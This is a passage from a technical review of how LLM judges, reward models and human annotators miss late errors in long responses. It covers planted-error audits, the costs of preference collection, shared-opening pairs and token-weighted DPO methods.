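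Responses of 1,000 tokens had one possible position for the error, those of 2,000 had two, and so on up to eight positions at 8,000 tokens. That makes 36 combinations of length and position, and 7,200 pairs across 100 prompts and two kinds of error. This total fits one error per pair, although some of the paper's wording suggests that longer responses contained more errors.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on two judges. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model, handled longer responses fairly well and was more accurate when the error was near the end. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) did well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as responses grew longer. It was less accurate when the error was in the middle than near the beginning or end.

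Because the two copies are nearly identical, differences in length or style can't explain these results. But there are only 100 pairs for each position, length and kind of error, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around any one accuracy can extend 10 points either side. The test also covers only one judge of each kind, both from 2024, so the contrast may be specific to these two models. It provides no evidence about proofs, because the researchers left out the mathematical prompts to avoid disrupting the logic.

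Judges' accuracy may not decline with length on every task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four newer judges, including Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.6, on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of them, but the relationship varied too much between datasets to conclude that it always does. The longer texts may also have been harder to judge for reasons other than length, a problem the planted-error test avoids.

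The main part of *Long-form RewardBench* shows large differences between kinds of writing. Most reward models were right on about 70 per cent of the maths pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language-model judge, was right on 90.2 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning that such judges can do before giving a verdict. On writing tasks, where the judge had to pick the best of four responses, a reward model had the highest score, 83.1 per cent. But language models supplied the labels for those tasks, so this score measures agreement with other automated judges.

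### Learning from openings and reacting to endings

The reward model's late advantage seems to conflict with the finding that reward models lose little when they train on only the first half of each response. The apparent conflict is stronger because Skywork trained this model on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, the same dataset in which Nikulkov's best models picked the winner from the first halves with 89 per cent accuracy.

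Both findings can be true, because a response with a better first half usually has a better second half as well. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences in quality between two responses in their first and second halves. Suppose that both follow a standard normal distribution, that their correlation is 0.8, and that a judge gives the second half three times as much weight:

$$S = d_1 + 3d_2$$

The correlation between $d_1$ and the overall difference $S$ is then

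$$\frac{1 + 3(0.8)}{\sqrt{1 + 9 + 6(0.8)}} \approx 0.88$$

With this correlation, the response ahead after the first half wins about 84 per cent of the time, even though a planted error lowers the score three times as much in the second half as in the first. A judge can therefore have high prefix accuracy and still react mainly to endings.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the late advantage comes from training. The two inputs in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only afterwards, so the model may learn to focus on later text. This would explain why a reward model attends to the response more than the prompt, but not why it favours the end of the response over the start. The high midpoint accuracy on Skywork data also shows the responses in those pairs often differ early.

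A modified version of the explanation is more plausible. If most training responses were much shorter than 8,000 tokens, the informative text was always fairly close to the last token, and the model may have learned to rely on text at that distance. Huang and colleagues did find that training reward models on longer responses made little difference to their overall accuracy, but they didn't report accuracy by error position.

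The bias could also exist before any preference training. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that the weights of GPT-2, a much older model, favour nearby tokens. Alternatively, correct text after an early error may dilute the error's effect, as it partly did in Nikulkov's Fibonacci example.

Researchers could test the training explanation by training one reward model on pairs that differ only in their first halves and another on pairs that differ only in their second halves. If training causes the late advantage, the advantage should shrink or reverse in the first model. If it persists in both, the way the models compute the score is the more likely cause.

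### Early text can matter more

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. Language-model judges had to decide whether a short answer to a factual question was correct after seeing the reasoning behind it. The researchers inserted four irrelevant statements at the start or end of the reasoning. The statements were either all true, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, or all false, for example with 365 changed to 100. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted.

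| Judge | Nothing inserted | True, at start | True, at end | False, at start | False, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

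Inserting statements at the start lowered acceptance more than inserting them at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a person who sees an early error and distrusts everything after it, but most of the drop occurred even when the inserted statements were true. Comparing false statements with true ones in the same place isolates the effect of an error. For Qwen3-14B, making the statements false lowered acceptance by about 5 points at the start and 14 at the end. For Qwen3-8B, it lowered acceptance by 13 and 10 points. For GPT-4o, it raised acceptance by 5 points at the start and lowered it by 3 at the end.

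The experiment shows that an irrelevant opening makes these judges reject more answers, but it does not show that they detect early errors better. The judges also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them more sensitive to the interruption.

### Errors in financial documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, asked models to find errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. GPT-4o planted the errors using examples from financial experts, and experts then checked the results. The 4,123 errors ranged from impossible dates to growth figures that contradicted a table elsewhere. A model had to identify both the faulty sentence and the type of error.

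In this August 2026 study, seven of nine models scored highest on errors in the final third of the document. Average scores were 7.1 for errors at the beginning, 6.5 in the middle and 10.4 at the end. The higher score at the end is much clearer than the lower score in the middle, though He and colleagues describe the middle as the hardest part. The best of the nine models, Qwen3-14B, scored slightly higher at the beginning (22.7) than at the end (20.6).

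The paper doesn't give a unit for these scores. They can't be the share of errors found across the full benchmark, because Qwen3-14B found 37.5 per cent of all errors, which is higher than its score for any of the three positions. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing positions, and even that comparison is uncertain because the types of error weren't matched across positions. If more of the impossible dates were near the end, a model would score higher there without having any positional bias.

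An audit should also count false alarms, because a judge that flags almost everything will appear to notice errors wherever they are. In the study, GPT-4o, which is missing from the comparison by position, found 67 per cent of the errors, but only 38 per cent of its reports were correct.

### Preferring something late is different from missing it

In *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues tested how placement affects preferences when there is no error to find. They took 258 chatbot conversations and inserted the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People and eight language-model judges compared the versions in pairs, with the advertisement either labelled as sponsored or not. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each position, and the four scores add up to 1.

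For unlabelled advertisements, people preferred the late position inside the answer (0.35) to the position after it (0.28). Seven of the eight judges ranked the position after the answer highest. Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.69, compared with 0.18 for the late position. For labelled advertisements, people agreed with the judges in preferring the position after the answer, but less strongly (0.36 among people and 0.85 for Claude).

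Some of that gap in strength may arise because a single model can apply the same preference every time, while the human score pools the choices of about 30 people who may have disagreed with each other. The reversal for unlabelled advertisements is better evidence that models and people have different preferences.

The judges' preference for late advertisements probably wasn't due to overlooking them. When Claude compared unlabelled versions, it preferred overall the one with the more noticeable advertisement only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people. It seems to have noticed how visible the advertisement was and counted that against the response. A team that uses such a judge to compare layouts may therefore learn which placement the judge prefers rather than which its users prefer.

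Ai and colleagues also swapped the order in which the judges saw the two versions. On average, the judges gave inconsistent answers in 31 per cent of comparisons, and the most stable judge did so in 24 per cent. Any test of position within a response must therefore also control for the order of the responses.

### When the evidence isn't in the text

Sometimes a judge misses an error because nothing in the text reveals it, and the error's position then makes no difference. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak give an example in which a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of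 $100 to $300 per square foot.

In the October study, three judges assessed 1,100 human-labeled claims with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracies were 0.565 to 0.587 without it and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad claims that a judge flags and the share of good claims that it accepts, so 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

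Kumar and colleagues also sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. Adding the source raised the detection rate by an average of 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the text. These figures are less certain than the balanced accuracies, because some depend on another model's judgment of whether a complaint matches a known error. On one dataset, a stricter matching rule removed the gain from adding the source.

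Missing evidence seems to be a bigger problem for judges than buried evidence. Hiding the right source among as many as ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. When a research report misuses a citation, as the invented wine report does with the GoLo article, the judge's sensitivity to position matters little unless the judge has the cited article.

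### How to audit a judge

An audit should measure how often a judge detects the same error when only its position in the text changes. The hardest part is moving the error without changing its meaning or importance.

| Genre | What to plant | How to move it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | A false sentence that makes sense on its own | Insert it after an early, middle or late paragraph |
| Proof | An invalid inference in one of several independent cases | Change the order of the cases |
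| Program | A bug in one of several independent functions | Change the order of the functions |
| Research report | A claim that its cited source contradicts | Move the self-contained section that includes it |

A proof that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 3 can treat $n = 3k$, $n = 3k+1$ and $n = 3k+2$ as separate cases, so a flawed case can come first, second or third without changing the proof's words or length. Moving an error is harder when the steps depend on each other. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted numerical errors into solutions to school-level maths problems. The model's accuracy on the final answer fell by about 15 per cent when the error was in the second of four steps and about 52 per cent when it was in the last. A judge that penalises the later error more may be responding correctly to its consequences.

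*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for planting realistic errors in long documents. A language model lists the main claims of a research paper and edits one or more passages to undermine one of those claims. It then finds every other passage that the change affects, so that a judge gets credit for pointing to any of them. When researchers checked 118 of these errors by hand, 110 were valid.

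Xi and colleagues discarded errors that the model could find again after writing them. This step is unsuitable for an audit of position. If the model is better at finding late errors, the step removes more of the easy late ones and hides the bias that the audit is meant to measure. It's better to choose the errors first and then test every one at every position.

The audit itself can follow these steps:

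1. Choose 200 documents of similar length in each genre, and make a sound and a faulty version for the early, middle and late positions. The sound version should have a correct passage of the same length in place of the error.
2. Have someone who knows the subject confirm that each error is real and equally serious in all three places.
3. For a reward model, score both versions and record the size of the gap as well as which one scores higher. For a language-model judge, show each pair in both orders and ask for a quotation of the deciding passage.
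4. Give a language-model judge some sound documents on their own and ask whether they contain an error, to measure false alarms.
5. Report the results separately for each genre and position, then repeat the audit at another length.

With four genres, a language-model judge must make 4,800 comparisons at each length. If it guesses whenever it misses the error, its detection rate is twice its accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 85 per cent for late errors and 70 per cent for errors in the middle would mean detection rates of 70 and 40 per cent. With 200 documents, the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend roughly 10 to 13 points either side of those rates. The quotations help to check the guessing assumption, because a judge may pick the sound version for an irrelevant reason. For proofs, the judge can name the first step that contains an error instead.

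Reports need two rounds of testing, one with the cited sources and one without. If the judge detects errors poorly throughout the report without the sources but well throughout with them, it was missing evidence. If it still misses errors in the middle when it has the sources, having it check one section at a time may help.

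## Planning a collection that differs by kind of writing

A team that collects preferences on several kinds of writing needs different reading rules for each. Having people read everything in full wastes money on short answers, while letting them read everything quickly lets bad proofs through. The work can go in this order:

1. Sort the prompts by what it takes to find a serious flaw in a response.
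2. Run a pilot in each group, with people who read both responses in full.
3. Show only the openings to other people, and estimate prefix accuracy for each group.
4. Choose the unit of judgment, such as the whole response, a step, a section or a claim.
5. Set the reading rules, and pay enough for people to follow them.
6. Collect the labels, including some on pairs that share an opening.
7. Audit the labels, and any model trained on them, with held-out pairs that differ only late.

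### Sorting the prompts

The subject of a prompt and the product it came from are both poor guides to how people should judge the responses. "Why can't there be a largest prime number?" needs a proof even when someone types it into a chatbot. "Is 221 prime?" is also a mathematics question, but one line is enough to answer it, because 221 is 13 × 17.

It is more useful to ask what someone would have to do to discover that a good-looking response is bad.

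| How a serious flaw comes to light | Example prompt | Unit of judgment | Reading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the answer | "How long do I boil an egg?" | Whole response | Full reading, unless the pilot shows that openings are enough |
| Following every step | "Why can't there be a largest prime number?" | First-error step, then the whole proof | Stop at a fatal error, but read to the end before accepting |
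| Running it | "Make a page that splits a restaurant bill" | What the program does, then how easy it is to maintain | Try the same list of inputs on both programs |
| Opening a source | "Should our town buy electric buses? Cite evidence" | Sections and a few central claims, then the whole report | Trace each main conclusion to its source |

A language model can do the first sort of prompts by kind of writing if people check a sample. If 5 per cent of the prompts labelled as chat ask for proofs, a random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them, enough to notice the problem. The team should check the sorting again once it has the responses, because a model may answer a casual question with two lines or two thousand words.

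When it is unclear which group a prompt belongs in, it should go to the slower one. Putting a chat question in the proof group wastes a few minutes, but a proof in the chat group may be labeled by someone who never read as far as the faulty step.

Sections are easier to compare when both reports follow the same outline. *FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that drafts each section at up to three levels of effort from one short plan and lets the user choose a draft for each section. The interface is designed to save computation, but a preference collection could also fix the outline and generate two versions of every section. Those pairs wouldn't show which outline people prefer, so some pairs should still differ in structure.

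### Running the pilot

Suppose three people read each pair in full and their majority sets the label. A fourth person also reads in full, to measure the accuracy of full reading, and a fifth sees only the openings. If a pair of reports takes 12 minutes to read in full and 3 minutes for the openings, 400 pairs take 340 hours. The same number of chat pairs, at 3 minutes in full and 1.2 minutes for the openings, takes 88 hours. The labels from full reading can go into the final collection, so most of these hours aren't extra work.

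With 400 pairs, each accuracy has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about plus or minus 5 points. Where tests or a known answer can determine the winner, they should replace the majority vote, because three people can all miss the same flaw.

A pilot needs spare pairs because some judgments will be unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use personal information, excluded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. At that rate, a team that wants 400 usable judgments would need to collect about 475.

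Ten people in that study judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If the errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation for proof judges, each judgment matches a person's settled preference about 80 per cent of the time. Repeating a few dozen pairs in the pilot shows how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from each person's inconsistency.

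### What an hour of reading buys

Opening-only labels are cheaper but less accurate, so the team needs a common measure. One is the information in a label:

$$I(p) = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of the labels and $H$ is binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A label that is always right carries 1 bit about which response is better, and a label chosen by coin toss carries none. The formula assumes that both responses are equally likely to be better, that mistakes are equally common in both directions, and that errors are independent across labels.

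The table uses invented accuracies and times, with 300 hours to spend on each kind of writing.

| Kind of writing and reading | Accuracy | Minutes per label | Bits per label | Labels in 300 hours | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, full | 0.72 | 3 | 0.145 | 6,000 | 867 |
| Chat, openings | 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.119 | 15,000 | 1,781 |
| Reports, full | 0.70 | 12 | 0.119 | 1,500 | 178 |
| Reports, openings | 0.55 | 3 | 0.007 | 6,000 | 43 |

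For chat, reading only the openings yields about twice as much information per minute as reading the full answers. For reports, reading the whole text yields about four times as much as reading only the openings, even though it produces a quarter as many labels. The totals don't justify spending all the team's time on chat, because information about preferences in chat can't replace information about preferences in reports.

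There is a shortcut that uses the retained share $R(c)$, the part of the above-chance accuracy that survives when judges see only the openings. For accuracies fairly close to one half, $I(p)$ is roughly proportional to $(p-0.5)^2$. Openings therefore give more information per minute when

$$R(c) > \sqrt{\frac{t_{\text{opening}}}{t_{\text{full}}}}$$

where $t$ is the time per label. In the chat example, $R(c)$ is 0.91 and the threshold is 0.63. For reports, the retained share is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.50, so openings would need an accuracy of about 60 per cent to break even. A pilot with 400 pairs can just about distinguish 55 per cent from 60.

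Average accuracy can hide some useful labels. People who read only a report's opening might reach 55 per cent by having a slightly better than even chance of being right on every pair. Or they might be certain and correct about one pair in ten, for example because one report is in the wrong language, and guess on the rest. In the second case, a "can't tell" button would separate the good labels from the guesses and raise the average yield of each three-minute reading from 0.007 bits to 0.1.

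It therefore makes sense to let annotators stop early when they find a fault that is on a short written list of disqualifying faults. Letting them stop whenever they feel sure is riskier, because they can be confident and wrong, as were the developers who judged insecure programs for Liu and colleagues.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

The calculation is too kind to openings in one respect, because people who read the same opening tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the better report has the better opening in 60 per cent of pairs, and each opening reader picks the report with the better opening 75 per cent of the time. Their accuracy is

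$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

This is the accuracy in the table, but extra labels help much less than they would if readers' errors were independent. The majority of 11 opening readers, who together spend 33 minutes, is right on about 59 per cent of pairs. Adding more opening readers can't raise this above 60 per cent, because in the other 40 per cent of pairs a larger group is more likely to choose the worse report. Three full readers, each right on 70 per cent of pairs and with independent errors, together spend 36 minutes, and their majority is right on 78 per cent of pairs.

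Labelling more pairs doesn't solve the problem either. A reward model trained on a million labels based only on openings will learn very precisely which openings people like. It can learn about evidence on page six only to the extent that good evidence and good openings go together in the training data, and that correlation may weaken once later models are optimised to write good openings.

The same caution applies to chat, where labelers who read only the opening may miss a rare but dangerous last sentence, even if openings have a retained share of 0.91. A team that uses opening-only labels for chat should send a random tenth of the pairs to labelers who read the full answers, and review the pairs on which the two groups disagree.

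### Reading rules and pay

Payment per judgment rewards people who skip the endings. The human evaluation in *MAUVE* (2021), a paper on measuring the gap between human and machine text, aimed to pay $16 an hour and assumed each judgment would take 1.5 minutes, which comes to 40 cents a judgment. The average judgment took 47 seconds, so an annotator working at that pace earned about $31 an hour. The researchers excluded judgments under 25 seconds, but someone who took 26 seconds could earn about $55 an hour.

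Hourly pay removes this incentive, though the team then has to check for people who leave the page open and do something else. If the team has to pay per judgment, it should base the rate on the number of words and the time that careful readers took in the pilot. The minimum time should also increase with the length of the text.

Before the main work starts, screening can test whether annotators read to the end. *RankGen* (2022), a paper on ranking possible continuations of a text, had annotators complete 20 practice pairs and required 80 per cent accuracy. For proofs and reports, at least half of the practice pairs should have a deciding flaw near the end. An annotator who catches early flaws but misses late ones needs different advice from one who misses both.

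The written guidelines matter too. The *MAUVE* guidelines told annotators not to worry if a text ended abruptly, which was sensible because the texts were samples of a fixed length. In a collection of finished responses, the same instruction would lead annotators to ignore a missing conclusion or an unfinished function.

For chat prompts, it is usually enough for annotators to read both responses in full as they normally would. Long reports need the protocol described earlier, in which annotators read one response and then the other. Any group in which annotators fail the late practice pairs needs enforced reading.

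### Pairs with a shared opening

The surest way to keep a label from depending on the opening is to give both responses the same opening. The team keeps the first part of a response, has a model write two different endings, and asks which whole response is better. The two proofs about $n^3 - n$ work the same way, since their first three steps are identical.

People have compared continuations of a shared passage for years. In *RankGen*, they read a passage of 200 to 250 words and chose between two continuations of 80 to 100 words. This layout also saves time, because annotators need to read the shared part only once. If two 1,800-word reports share their first 900 words, an annotator reads 2,700 words instead of 3,600.

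*BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs automatically to train search agents, which are models that look things up over many turns before answering. It cuts an agent's record near the end, samples a new ending and keeps the pair only if one ending succeeds and the other fails. On hard questions, it moves the cut back one step at a time until the result changes or the budget runs out. This works well when a program can check the answer, but would be slow with human judges.

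In a preliminary test, they stopped agents just before the final answer and sampled 32 new endings from the same point. The share of questions with at least one correct ending was 10 to 25 per cent higher than the success rate of a single attempt. This figure overstates how often one new ending would change the result, because only one of the 32 had to be correct. But it shows that openings that led to failure often could have led to success, which is why endings deserve attention.

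Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Locally*, used shared openings to make models reason more briefly. When a model seemed to be repeating reasoning it had already settled, they kept the text up to that point, sampled eight new endings and paired the shortest correct one with the longer original. After DPO on these pairs, the model's output on mathematics was 42 to 45 per cent shorter, with accuracy the same or better. They kept at most three pairs from any question so that a few questions with many possible cutting points wouldn't dominate. That limit is worth copying, but a general collection shouldn't always prefer the shorter ending, or models will learn brevity rather than quality.

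The endings should also come from the same writer. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025), the preferred ending comes from an expert's record and the rejected one from the model in training. Both endings follow the same history, but a learner may tell them apart by style without learning which action was better.

Shared openings make a comparison less natural. Users rarely see two responses that match for a page and then diverge, and a model may write an awkward ending to another model's opening. Cutting at the end of a sentence, step or section and letting the original model write both endings reduces the awkwardness. If the opening contains a fatal error, both endings will usually fail, so the opening of a proof or program needs to be checked first.

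Discarding endings that come out equally good also distorts the data, because the remaining pairs exaggerate how often endings matter. The team should record how many it discards. If only 5 per cent of new endings change the winner in chat but 40 per cent do in proofs, that is direct evidence that endings affect preferences more often in proofs.

A more controlled alternative is to change only one fact. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) compares X-ray reports that differ in a single finding, and argues that such pairs can teach a model the right preference for every finding if they cover enough different contexts. This method suits reports made of separate findings better than essays, where changing one claim may make the next paragraph nonsensical.

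A reasonable starting point for the slower groups is to have the two responses share an opening in about a fifth of the pairs. The rest should be ordinary pairs, because a model also has to learn how to begin a response.

### How many judgments a weak preference needs

Before collecting labels to compare two models, the team should work out whether it can afford an answer. Lee gives the number of independent judgments needed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

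$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the true win rate and one half. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of judgments needed. The hours below are calculated from the invented times for full reading.

| True win rate | Judgments needed | Hours for chat | Hours for reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 3 | 13 |
| 60% | 263 | 13 | 53 |
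| 55% | 1,052 | 53 | 210 |
| 52% | 6,575 | 329 | 1,315 |

These numbers exclude ties. In the Chatbot Arena data that Lee analysed, the typical tie rate was 11 per cent overall and 21 per cent for closely matched models. Detecting a 55 per cent win rate could therefore take about 1,330 judgments, including ties.

Lee recommends estimating $\delta$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In the paper's example, one model wins 56 per cent of 50 judgments, which implies that 731 are needed. But with a pilot of 50, the true win rate could easily be anywhere from 42 to 70 per cent, so the number needed could be anywhere from 66 to practically unlimited. It's safer to plan for the smallest preference that would change a decision. If nobody would switch models for a 52 per cent win rate, there is no reason to pay for the 6,575 judgments needed to detect it.

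Each group of prompts needs its own sample. If a model wins 60 per cent of chat pairs and 40 per cent of proof pairs, pooling equal numbers of each gives a win rate of 50 per cent and hides the difference.

The judgments also have to be independent. If they all share some error, so that any two have a correlation of $\rho$, then matching $n_0$ independent judgments takes

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1 - n_0\rho}$$

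With $n_0 = 1{,}051$ and $\rho = 0.0001$, the requirement rises to 1,174. With $\rho = 0.001$, the denominator is negative and no number of judgments is enough. Lee calls this a worst case and found almost no such correlation in Chatbot Arena, where nearly every prompt appeared only once for each pair of models. A team that asks 20 people about each of 50 pairs is more exposed to this correlation than one that asks one person about each of 1,000. Spreading labels over new prompts reduces errors tied to particular prompts, but it doesn't reduce a bias towards openings, because annotators bring that bias to every prompt.

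Lee also suggests using a curated set of prompts when money is short, because results vary less from prompt to prompt. The data only partly support this. Prompt-to-prompt variation was about a third lower on MT-Bench, a curated benchmark, than on Chatbot Arena, but the typical winning margin was also slightly smaller, at 28.5 points from an even split compared with 32.1.

### Training on late differences

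Labels that mark a step or section give the training method the location of the difference, which token weighting has to estimate from the text and a label on the whole response.

Step-DPO, a 2024 method, starts from the first wrong step in a worked solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and trains on a correct and an incorrect continuation. The correct steps get no penalty, but Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that somebody has to find the error and generate new continuations. In a collection with first-error labels, the harder of these two tasks, finding the error, is already done.

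*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) masks the opening tokens that the preferred and rejected responses share. With standard DPO, this doesn't change the loss, because the terms for those tokens cancel. Masking can matter for methods such as SimPO that divide by each response's length, because the shared terms don't cancel when the lengths differ.

When two responses differ in only a few tokens, DPO can lower the probability of both. It rewards the gap between them, so the loss can still improve as long as the rejected response falls further. The team should track the probability of the preferred response during training. If it drops, one remedy is to add a loss term that rewards the preferred response directly.

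Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, gave each paragraph of a long report its own reward. A model wrote eight candidates for the next paragraph from the same preceding text, and an automated judge scored each for fit to the outline, coherence and relevance. The method raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 35.85 to 38.84 and beat training with a single reward for the whole document. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied both the rewards and the evaluation, although a second judge ranked the methods in the same order. None of the three criteria covers whether sources support the claims, so a paragraph that misuses a citation could get full marks.

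Se-DPO and GAW-PO, two methods from the second half of 2026, use only ordinary whole-response labels. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, multiply each token's term in the DPO loss by a credit $c_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\sum_t c_t^w\,\hat r_t^w - \sum_t c_t^l\,\hat r_t^l\right), \qquad \hat r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

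A small network sets each token's credit from the size of $\hat r_t$ and the reference model's uncertainty at that token. The credits average 1 within each response and change during training. Tokens whose probability has already moved a lot tend to get more credit. Since DPO usually changes the first tokens most, this could strengthen a bias towards the start of a response, but the paper doesn't report credit by position.

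With Llama 3 8B, Se-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (50.6 per cent against 40.8) and Arena-Hard (43.3 against 36.2), but a lower average score on MT-Bench (6.9 against 8.2). Its AlpacaEval 2 responses were about a fifth longer, though its length-controlled win rate was also higher.

The results by category come from a second Llama run with different preference labels. Se-DPO scored above 9 out of 10 for writing, role-play, science and humanities, but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. There are no matching category scores for DPO, but it averaged 8.0 across eight equally weighted categories. Even if DPO scored 10 in each of the other five, its combined score for reasoning, coding and mathematics must have been higher than Se-DPO's.

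GAW-PO changes only the penalty on rejected tokens. A rejected response often contains correct text, such as valid arithmetic before a wrong conclusion, and DPO pushes all of it down. Dutulescu and colleagues calculate how much each rejected token's gradient, the direction in which it would change the model, agrees with the gradient of preferred text. If $s_t$ is that agreement, the weight on the penalty is

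$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between about 0.27 and 0.73. In the three printed examples, larger weights tend to fall where the rejected response first goes wrong. That weighting suits pairs whose responses diverge late, though three examples are too few to establish how often it happens.

GAW-PO averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks, and DPO averaged 41.02. GAW-PO gained more than 4 points on a set of reasoning puzzles but lost 3.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its learning rate was also five times as high as DPO's, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. A test with much looser regularisation ($\beta = 0.002$) is more informative, because only the weights differed between versions. The uniform version gave every rejected token the same weight, and the random version assigned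 weights at random.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 30.0 | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 35.0 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

HumanEval+ alone accounts for more than half of the average advantage over uniform weights. On MATH, carefully chosen weights did no better than random ones. These results support using the method for code but give no reason to use it for mathematics, and a team that reported only the average would miss that difference.

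Assigning credit to smaller parts of a response can also make it less reliable. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting a noisy whole-response score among tokens can amplify the noise, and that sentences are a more stable unit. It estimates each sentence's contribution by replacing the sentence and measuring the change in the reward model's score. But if the reward model doesn't penalize a bad last step, replacing that step will barely change the score. Instead of splitting a score, *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that at every position the winner's next token is preferable to the loser's. In two long reports, most of those comparisons would be between unrelated words.

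All these weighting methods redistribute credit from an existing label, so they can't recover a flaw that the annotator never reached. For proofs, first-error labels are usually worth collecting before trying any token weighting. For reports, section judgments and claim checks serve the same purpose. Weighting is a cheaper option when annotators read the full text carefully but their labels don't show where the difference was.

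### The final audit and signs of failure

Before collection starts, the team should set aside about 200 pairs per group that differ only in a flaw near the end, plus versions with the same flaw moved near the start. It should not use any of these pairs for training or for tuning the guidelines. After collection, a sample of annotators judges them alongside ordinary work, and the team runs the trained reward model on them as it would when auditing an automated judge. Even if a reward model does well on standard benchmarks, one that ranks 85 per cent of the early-flaw pairs correctly but only 55 per cent of the late-flaw pairs has learned to judge mainly by openings.

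| Failure | Symptom | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified prompts | Opening readers and full readers disagree mostly on a few kinds of prompt within one group | Move those prompts to a slower group and label them again |
| Rushed reading | Time per judgment barely rises with length, and annotators catch early flaws but miss late ones | Change the pay, then enforce reading |
| Padded endings | The longer ending wins even when the extra text adds nothing, and the trained model's responses get longer | Match the lengths of endings, and include pairs in which padding should lose |
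| Polished openings | The new model beats the old one by more when judges see only the openings | Add shared-opening pairs and labels on steps or sections |

When two responses share an opening, a check for padding needs to compare the lengths of their endings. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese language model, describes dropping preference pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That rule is too weak for responses with a shared opening. If two responses share 800 tokens and have endings of 100 and 500, one ending is five times as long as the other, but the total lengths differ by a factor of only 1.44, so the rule would keep the pair. A more direct test is to take a finished response, add a paragraph that repeats earlier points, and see whether annotators or the reward model prefer the padded version.

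Polished openings are the hardest failure to notice because they raise the usual scores. Suppose a new model beats the old one in 65 per cent of report pairs when judges see only the first page, but in 52 per cent when they read everything and check the sources. The team has probably taught it to write better summaries. If the share of claims supported by their sources hasn't risen either, more labels of the same kind will raise the first win rate but not the second.
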